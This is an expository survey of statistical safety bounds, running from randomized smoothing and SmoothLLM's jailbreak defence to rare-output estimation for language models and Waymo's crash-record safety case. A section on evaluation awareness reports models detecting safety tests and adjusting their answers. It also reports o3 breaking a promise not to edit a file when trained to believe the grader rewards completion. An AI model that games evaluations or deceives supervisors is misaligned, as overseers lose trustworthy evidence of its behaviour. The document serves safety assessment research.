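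A different response is to change the perturbation set. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) find the 500 training images most similar to x, identify the main directions in which these differ, and add noise only in those directions. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where real images vary most. For a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

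The two percentages cover different sets of changes, so the 92% is not a stronger version of the 45%. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 of the many thousands of directions in an image, and an attacker can use the others. The certificate also assumes that the noise keeps the shape chosen for the original image, but a deployed system would receive only the changed image and would have to estimate the shape from that. The method therefore suits claims about natural variation better than claims about attackers.

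### From pixels to prompts

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, nevertheless adapted the voting idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. Their main target was the adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They had noticed that randomly changing a small percentage of the suffix's characters often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

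SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. An automated judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer that has the majority label.

The certificate for this procedure assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working exactly when k or more of its characters have changed. The probability α that one random copy defeats the attack is then a matter of counting how often the random changes hit at least k characters of the suffix. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack:

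> P(success) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, ten copies give a success probability of 99.4%.

In experiments without the defence, one suffix attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2, both small open models. When the defence used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1%. Against an attack that works through the meaning of the prompt, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

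This certificate uses similar voting to the one for images, but it depends on k, whose value is an assumption about attackers that Robey and colleagues themselves call simplifying. Cohen and colleagues can calculate a radius from the votes on a given image, and that radius holds however the attacker found the change. Nobody can calculate k for an incoming prompt in the same way, because the operator doesn't know whether the prompt contains a suffix at all.

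### An assumption fitted to past attacks

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell quickly and then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, with randomly replaced characters, the fitted curve was

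> success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

On this curve, about 1.3% of attempts succeed no matter how many characters change, so no value of k satisfies the strict assumption. Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes, since Robey and colleagues found that judges sometimes classify a model's complaint about a garbled prompt as a jailbreak.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. In their example, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of such attacks, so it sets ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 0.05 at k = 6. Changing 10% of the characters in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix means 24 changes, and at least six of them land in the suffix about 98% of the time. So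 α is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. They suggest using ten copies, for which the formula gives a probability above 99.99% that the defense succeeds.

That last figure is too optimistic because the formula requires a value of ε that holds for the particular suffix used in the attack, while the curve is an average over many suffixes. Suppose one suffix in twenty still works after any random change and the other nineteen never do. The average attack success rate is still 5%, but the robust suffix works on every copy, so voting over more copies cannot raise the defence's success rate above 95%. The earlier clean-test example, with 30 questions and 100 wordings of each, had the same problem.

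The fitted numbers also vary with the model, the attack and the way the characters are changed, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a new curve for each combination. They assume the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the defence's random changes. Robey and colleagues did test one attack designed to counter SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary version, which gives some reassurance about that attack only.

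The adversary model for images limits how far an attacker can change the input, and the theorem covers every change within that limit. SmoothLLM's adversary model is instead an empirical assumption that future attacks will be about as fragile as those in the sample. Attackers who know about the defence have a strong incentive to look for prompts that survive random changes, and a curve fitted to older attacks would not show that they had found some.

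## Bounds on how often a language model gives a harmful answer

A more direct way than SmoothLLM's to support a claim about a language model is to run it many times, count the harmful answers and calculate an interval for the true rate. Testers usually choose the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and extends the zero-failure bound to any number of failures. Suppose x of n independent answers are harmful, and let X be the number that would be harmful in n fresh tries. The 95% interval runs between two rates:

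> Lower end: the rate at which P(X ≥ x) = 0.025

> Upper end: the rate at which P(X ≤ x) = 0.025

For 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the interval is 0.048% to 0.18%. For none in 10,000, it is 0 to 0.037%. This is a little wider than the rule of three gives, because the 5% chance of error is split between the two ends of the interval.

The interval's meaning depends on what varied between tries. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. If a tester repeats one prompt 10,000 times, the interval applies only to that prompt. If the tester draws a new prompt each time, it applies to the average rate of harmful answers over the distribution the prompts came from.

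### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times on five small open models. The requests contained no jailbreaks. For comparison, they generated a single answer to each request by always taking the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | In 10,000 tries |
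|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the automated judge's mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless.

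The chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst paraphrase. A tight bound for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about another prompt that means the same thing.

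Brute-force sampling takes too much computation to repeat for every paraphrase, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It requires access to the model's weights and produces an estimate, not a bound. The estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does give.

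### Searching the tree of possible answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) gives a way to compute a lower bound with no statistical uncertainty. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of reaching any point in it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading there. If three tokens with probabilities 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10 lead to text that is already harmful, the chance of a harmful answer is at least one in a million, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

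The method searches for such points and adds up their probabilities:

1. Take the most promising unfinished answer, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when giving harmful answers.
2. Extend it by each of the most likely next tokens, such as the top 10.
3. Ask a judge whether each extended answer is harmful. If it is, add its probability to the total and stop extending it.
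4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

A poor choice in the first step wastes effort but can't make the bound wrong, because the total includes only the probabilities of answers that the judge has labelled harmful.

Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 70 short answers, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0.2 the lower bound was only 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so a claim about the probability of harm is incomplete unless it states the temperature.

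The "judge" in this experiment was a list of three chemical names, so the result bounds only the chance that the answer contains one of them, and only for one prompt. A safety case needs an upper bound, but this is a lower bound, which can only refute a claim that the risk is smaller. To prove that the risk is at most one in a million, the search would have to find harmless answers that together account for at least 99.9999% of the probability, which is infeasible for all but very short answers. Nazeri and colleagues still take their upper bounds from sampling.

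### A program that writes the test prompts

To bound a model's behaviour over many prompts, a tester has to define which prompts count and how often each occurs. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. In one example, the tester supplies a network that links harmful questions with similar meanings. The program picks a random path through the network and asks the model the questions in that order, as one conversation. After many independent conversations, a Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the chance that a random conversation from this network includes a harmful answer.

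Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, as an adviser to a self-driving car. They found with high confidence that at least 90% of its responses were incorrect or unsafe in scenarios with a right turn in the rain. To test privacy, they sampled prompts and used a verifier to analyse the possible answers to each one. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address when given prompts designed to extract it.

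As in randomized smoothing, the tester draws the samples, so they are independent by design. The 24% applies to the prompts that the program generates, at the frequencies its author chose. The method does not check whether real users or attackers would write similar prompts.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Public chatbots answer billions of prompts a day, and a test of a few thousand can easily miss the ones that elicit harmful answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures from tests in which they had not yet appeared. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, some prompts have a higher elicitation probability than others, and the highest values show how the risk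 grows as the number of prompts increases.

Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests a straight-line relationship for large n:

> log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extended the line. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the formula implies that it halves again each time prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 would then have at least a 1% chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and one in 100,000 at least a 10% chance.

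For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 prompts, made from 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts came that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. Angell and colleagues later used their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer instead, and the estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%.

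These forecasts have no confidence level, so they can't replace the bound in a safety case, but they can indicate that a test with no harmful answers is misleading. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating probabilities too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. Each method was used to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token. The tests covered transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of Python code. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured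 using about 4 billion samples, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the network's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

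Importance sampling performed better than the other approach, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a bad input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of how often that hash occurs.

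On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method overestimated. Their own method moves towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities, so six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety assessor might, the recombination method scored better because it tended to overestimate.

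### Heuristic arguments

Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to develop heuristic arguments, a form of reasoning between sampling and proof. A heuristic argument is based on the network's weights, as a proof is, but treats quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. If a failure requires two internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 10,000, assuming independence gives a failure probability of one in 100 million, even if no test has shown the two together. A proof would have to allow for the possibility that they always occur together. Having to allow for the worst case also weakened the proofs about small transformers.

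However, new information can overturn the estimate. If the two features turn out to have a common cause, the true probability could be thousands of times higher.

The center's latest result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the distribution of inputs through a network without running any individual input. They describe the distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means and covariances and continues with measures of departure from a bell curve. At each layer, they calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights, leaving out the higher terms. They prove that, for layers of n units, this takes about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, if the network is wide enough for its depth and the target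 accuracy is high enough.

In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using the same amount of computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

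Nobody has extended this to trained networks. Training gives the weights a structure that makes the presumption of independence fail. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that an estimator would need the network's training history to find that structure.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness remains a problem even when the test prompts match real use. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models are increasingly able to detect safety tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that in June the firm Neo Research had found the same ability in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) adds in *Like US models, Chinese AI is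 learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

A model may recognize a test and still behave the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in a programming environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

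*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results substantially in opposite directions. For these models and situations, a bound calculated from the tests would have been too pessimistic. A developer can't assume that other bounds will err in the same direction, because the direction depends on what the model believes the test rewards.

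An experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research changed that belief directly. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, describes how the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying, and the other learned that it rewards honesty. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when trained to believe it rewards honesty.

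### Why more tests do not help

Let q be the failure rate in real use. Suppose the model recognizes a share d of the tests and never fails on those, but treats the rest like real use. Its failure rate in the tests is then (1 − d)q, and the bound from n clean tests becomes

> q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − d)), approximately, at 95% confidence

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognizes none of them, 1% if it recognizes 90%, and 10% if it recognizes 99%. If it recognizes them all, every result will be clean whatever the value of q, so more tests don't tighten the bound. For any smaller d, more tests do tighten it, but an assessor must know d to calculate the bound, and clean results alone can't reveal d.

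One remedy is to measure the difference between failure rates in tests and in real use, which OpenAI has started to track. If failures are one percentage point more common in real use, 3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 1.1% on the real-use rate, and more tests cannot bring it below 1%. Developers can measure this difference only for behaviour common enough to appear in both settings, which excludes catastrophes that have not happened.

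Developers can also make the tests harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI recommends using realistic data and realistic responses from the software tools, since inconsistencies can reveal the test, but gives no figures on how much this helps. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs automated auditors that look for misbehaviour. Internal use is real work, so there is no test to recognize, but the model could still behave differently if it knows it is monitored.

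Wu and Hilton propose a more ambitious remedy for a model that behaves well only when tested. The assessor defines an input distribution wide enough to include every input the model could meet in real use, then estimates the total probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. Suppose the distribution gives each real input at least a millionth of the probability it has in real use. A failure rate of one in 1,000 in real use would then add at least 10⁻⁹ to the total, so to rule out that rate, the assessor has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁹. Sampling can't feasibly show this, so the proposal needs methods for estimating the probability of rare events. It also needs a definition of catastrophe strict enough that random inputs never meet it by accident. Wu and Hilton tested their estimators on networks of at most four layers and studied only single-token outputs.

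## Safety claims for driverless cars

Road testing of driverless cars avoids two problems that affect tests of language models. Miles on public roads are real use, so there is less doubt about whether the test is realistic, and a crash is a physical event that can be identified without an automated judge. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But fatal crashes are so rare that even this distance is barely enough to measure their rate.

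### How Waymo approves a release

Before deployment, Waymo makes the top-level claim that a software release poses no unreasonable risk, a phrase also used in car-safety standards. The company decides whether a release is ready using its Safety Framework, a set of methods and approval guidelines. In the Safety Case, it then explains the system, the methods and the test results, and argues that they justify the decision.

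Waymo's approach starts with hazards in three layers: the car's hardware and software, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service. Within these layers, engineers define the acceptance criteria that a release must meet. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), which summarizes the approach, Waymo also has a separate procedure for assessing whether the claims, arguments and evidence are credible.

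*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes safety evidence from simulation, closed courses and public roads. Some simulations start from a real drive in which a trained operator took over from the software. Engineers simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, and the result depends partly on how they model other drivers' reactions. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

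Waymo makes the final decision in a readiness review, and approval covers a particular operating context. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that monitoring continues after approval to check whether the car meets the metrics on which the approval relied. The crash record is part of this monitoring, but Waymo says the record does not establish what level of safety is enough.

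### What the argument for a learned component needs

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover, but sets no pass mark such as a maximum crash rate. For a machine learning component, the developer has to argue that the training data suit the operating context, that the test data are independent of the training data, and that the system copes with inputs unlike those in either set. The developer must also choose measurements for detecting false claims in the safety case once the product is in use.

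AMLAS, a method from the University of York, concentrates on the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety argument. For example, if the car must stop for pedestrians at crossings, the developer might require the network to detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres, including at dusk and in rain. In the rest of the argument, the developer has to show that the data represent those conditions, that the trained network meets the requirement on data kept back for verification, and that it still does so once installed in the car.

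Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for similar systems for a British defence laboratory. One template adds a safety monitor with separate guards that check the surroundings, the health of the component and its behaviour. Another covers changes to the system over time. These documents help a developer find gaps in an argument, but they do not specify how much testing is enough.

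### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it matches human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If every mile is an independent test, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence gives

> (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

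A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. A single fatality along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the car is safer than human drivers can take much longer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports RAND's estimate that this would take about 5 billion miles for a car with a fatality rate 20% lower. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 54 at the human rate and 43 at the lower one. Over much shorter distances, luck could easily explain the difference.

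Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, but this does not complete RAND's test, which requires a run without fatalities. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, and its software has changed many times during those miles. The national fatality rate also includes rural roads and freeways, whereas Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets.

### The crash record to June 2026

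Less severe crashes are common enough to compare directly. The table gives rates per million miles for crashes involving a Waymo vehicle, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

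Assuming the human rates are exact, the intervals follow from about 3, 183 and 80 Waymo crashes respectively. Human drivers would have had about 58 of the most serious crashes over the same distance. One more for Waymo would lower its reduction from 95% to 93%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists.

The benefit differs greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with about 169 for human drivers. A car can do less to prevent a rear-end crash when the driver behind causes it.

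### Which human drivers?

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

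It is also easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles when comparing rates. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the national rates per million miles are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash has to compare its rate with the national rate for crashed vehicles.

About 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, according to a federal estimate. Waymo corrects for this, which raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would show about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injury crashes and airbag deployments, so those rates are probably too low, if anything.

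A more basic objection is that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has no crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

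In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published an independent study of Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Chance variation in the crash count alone gives that reduction a 95% interval of about 60% to 76%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

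The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. At their average rate across the four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance, so the 4% difference is very weak evidence.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the federal crash reports behind many of these comparisons and found that some apparent differences come from how operators run their fleets. For example, a tow is often used as a sign of a serious crash, but operators often tow a driverless car because it cannot resume driving, even if it has little damage. The reports include 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did. If every tow is counted, reversing crashes make up ten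 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

Empty cars also distort the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. About 52% of driverless vehicles in the reports had no passengers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The public still benefits from fewer injuries, but this part of the gap is not evidence of better driving.

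Jang used a language model to classify operators' written descriptions of crashes. The model identified the driverless car as the striking party in only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that it had struck the other party. Jang attributes this discrepancy to how operators describe their own crashes, and used the contact records for the main result. In serious rear-end crashes, those records show that driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

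Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers exclude such vehicles too. Treating both the same way is fair, but it means that a crash is not counted against a Waymo car that made other cars swerve into each other. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

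### Starting from partial beliefs

RAND's calculation uses only the test miles. An assessor usually has other evidence, such as simulations or the verification of a simple backup system that stops the car. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road data, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate. When there are few or no fatalities, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

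Conservative Bayesian inference, the cautious method from the first section, needs only a few defensible beliefs and uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, first applied it to cars with two beliefs about the unknown fatality rate X:

> P(X ≤ ε) = 0.9, where ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile

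> X is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile

The first is 90% confidence, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The second allows for accidents that no software could prevent, such as some caused by tyre failures.

The claim to support is that X is at most the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For a run with no fatalities, the least favourable prior puts all of its weight on two values. It places the 90% at ε, the highest rate that the belief allows, because a clean run is less likely there than at any lower rate. It places the other 10% just above p, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. After n clean miles, confidence in the claim is therefore

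> 0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / (0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ)

For this to reach 95%, the first term has to be 19 times the second:

> 9e^(n(p − ε)) = 19, so n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's distance. Most of the saving comes from the prior belief, since the miles only have to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the same method requires 476 million miles, well over RAND's figure. (RAND's 95% is a confidence level, not a probability that the car is safe.)

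A single fatality changes the result drastically. With the same 90% belief, the formula now requires about 1.6 billion miles. The least favourable prior places that 90% at the assumed minimum fatality rate, 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. The answer therefore depends on the assumed minimum, which had no effect when there were no fatalities.

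### New cities, new software and missing details

Suppose the car has driven the required 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to operate it in another. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles the car needs there, given the assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for it. The car needs no more miles if the assessor is certain, about 19 million at 99% confidence, and about 170 million at 80%.

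The last figure is more than the 69 million needed in the first city. The assessor had a direct reason to expect very high safety in the first city, but had only a doubtful comparison with the first city to rely on for the second. The same calculation applies when new software replaces old software. Adding up the miles of many releases, as RAND's formula would require for Waymo, assumes complete confidence that no release was worse than the one before it.

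Failures on different miles may also be correlated, because a storm or a confusing set of roadworks can cause a series of errors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that if an assessor has even a small doubt about independence, more failure-free driving can eventually lower their confidence. A very long run without failures is consistent with a safe car, but also with an unsafe car whose failures come in rare clusters. In the car example, the evidence eventually favours the second explanation, because the safe car still has a small failure rate and a perfectly clustered system could go even longer without a failure.

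*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) identifies a similar problem in how companies record failures. Its example is a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a simple log may record only that it failed.

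A cautious assessment can become less pessimistic when the log leaves out detail. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure. The evidence then allows for the possibility that good monitors never miss a danger. Under the least favourable prior, one missed danger in the log therefore proves that the monitor is bad, and no number of later successes restores confidence. If the log records only "one failure", without its type, a finite number of successes is enough. Setting a minimum rate for each type makes a finite number enough for the detailed log too, but that number can still be about 1,000 times as large as for the log without types.

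Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest value. Their results are in terms of the monitor's decisions, not miles, and apply only between major software updates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* explains that an answer is conservative only for a given claim, body of evidence and statistical model. A prior that is the worst case for one claim can give an optimistic answer for another.

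### The limit at one failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of some aircraft systems to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In separate 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli and Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot support such a claim for software. Supporting it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours (3 / 10⁻⁹) without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one system, or more than three centuries for a thousand copies.

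A Bayesian assessor who has no other evidence does no better. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, then after t clean hours the probability of another s clean hours is

> t / (t + s)

After a year without failures, there is only an even chance of another year without one.

At 25 miles per hour, the fatality rate for human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the aviation limit. Testing a car against the aviation limit would therefore take about 75 billion miles without a fatality, compared with 275 million to match human drivers. A million cars driving continuously could cover 75 billion miles in about four months, but a developer needs the evidence before putting a million cars on the road.

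### Evidence beyond clean miles

One way to address this limit is to use evidence from before the test, as conservative Bayesian inference does. But the initial belief can be harder to justify than the final claim. In the worked example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and supporting that rate with road testing alone would take about 27.5 billion miles. The belief therefore has to be based on the car's design. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. This is plausible if the backup only has to stop the car, but less convincing when stopping is dangerous or when the backup depends on the learned system to detect the hazard.

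A safety case can also use more than one line of argument. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a learned sensor has one branch about trials and another about the data and the development process. If the trials turn out to be unrepresentative, the second branch may still provide some support. It helps less if both branches share a mistake, for example if the developers and testers overlooked the same road condition.

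Staged deployment requires a smaller safety claim at each step. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small fleet and expands it as the cars accumulate incident-free miles. At the start, the assessor only has to show that the car will probably be safe until the next review, not that it will be safe for billions of miles.

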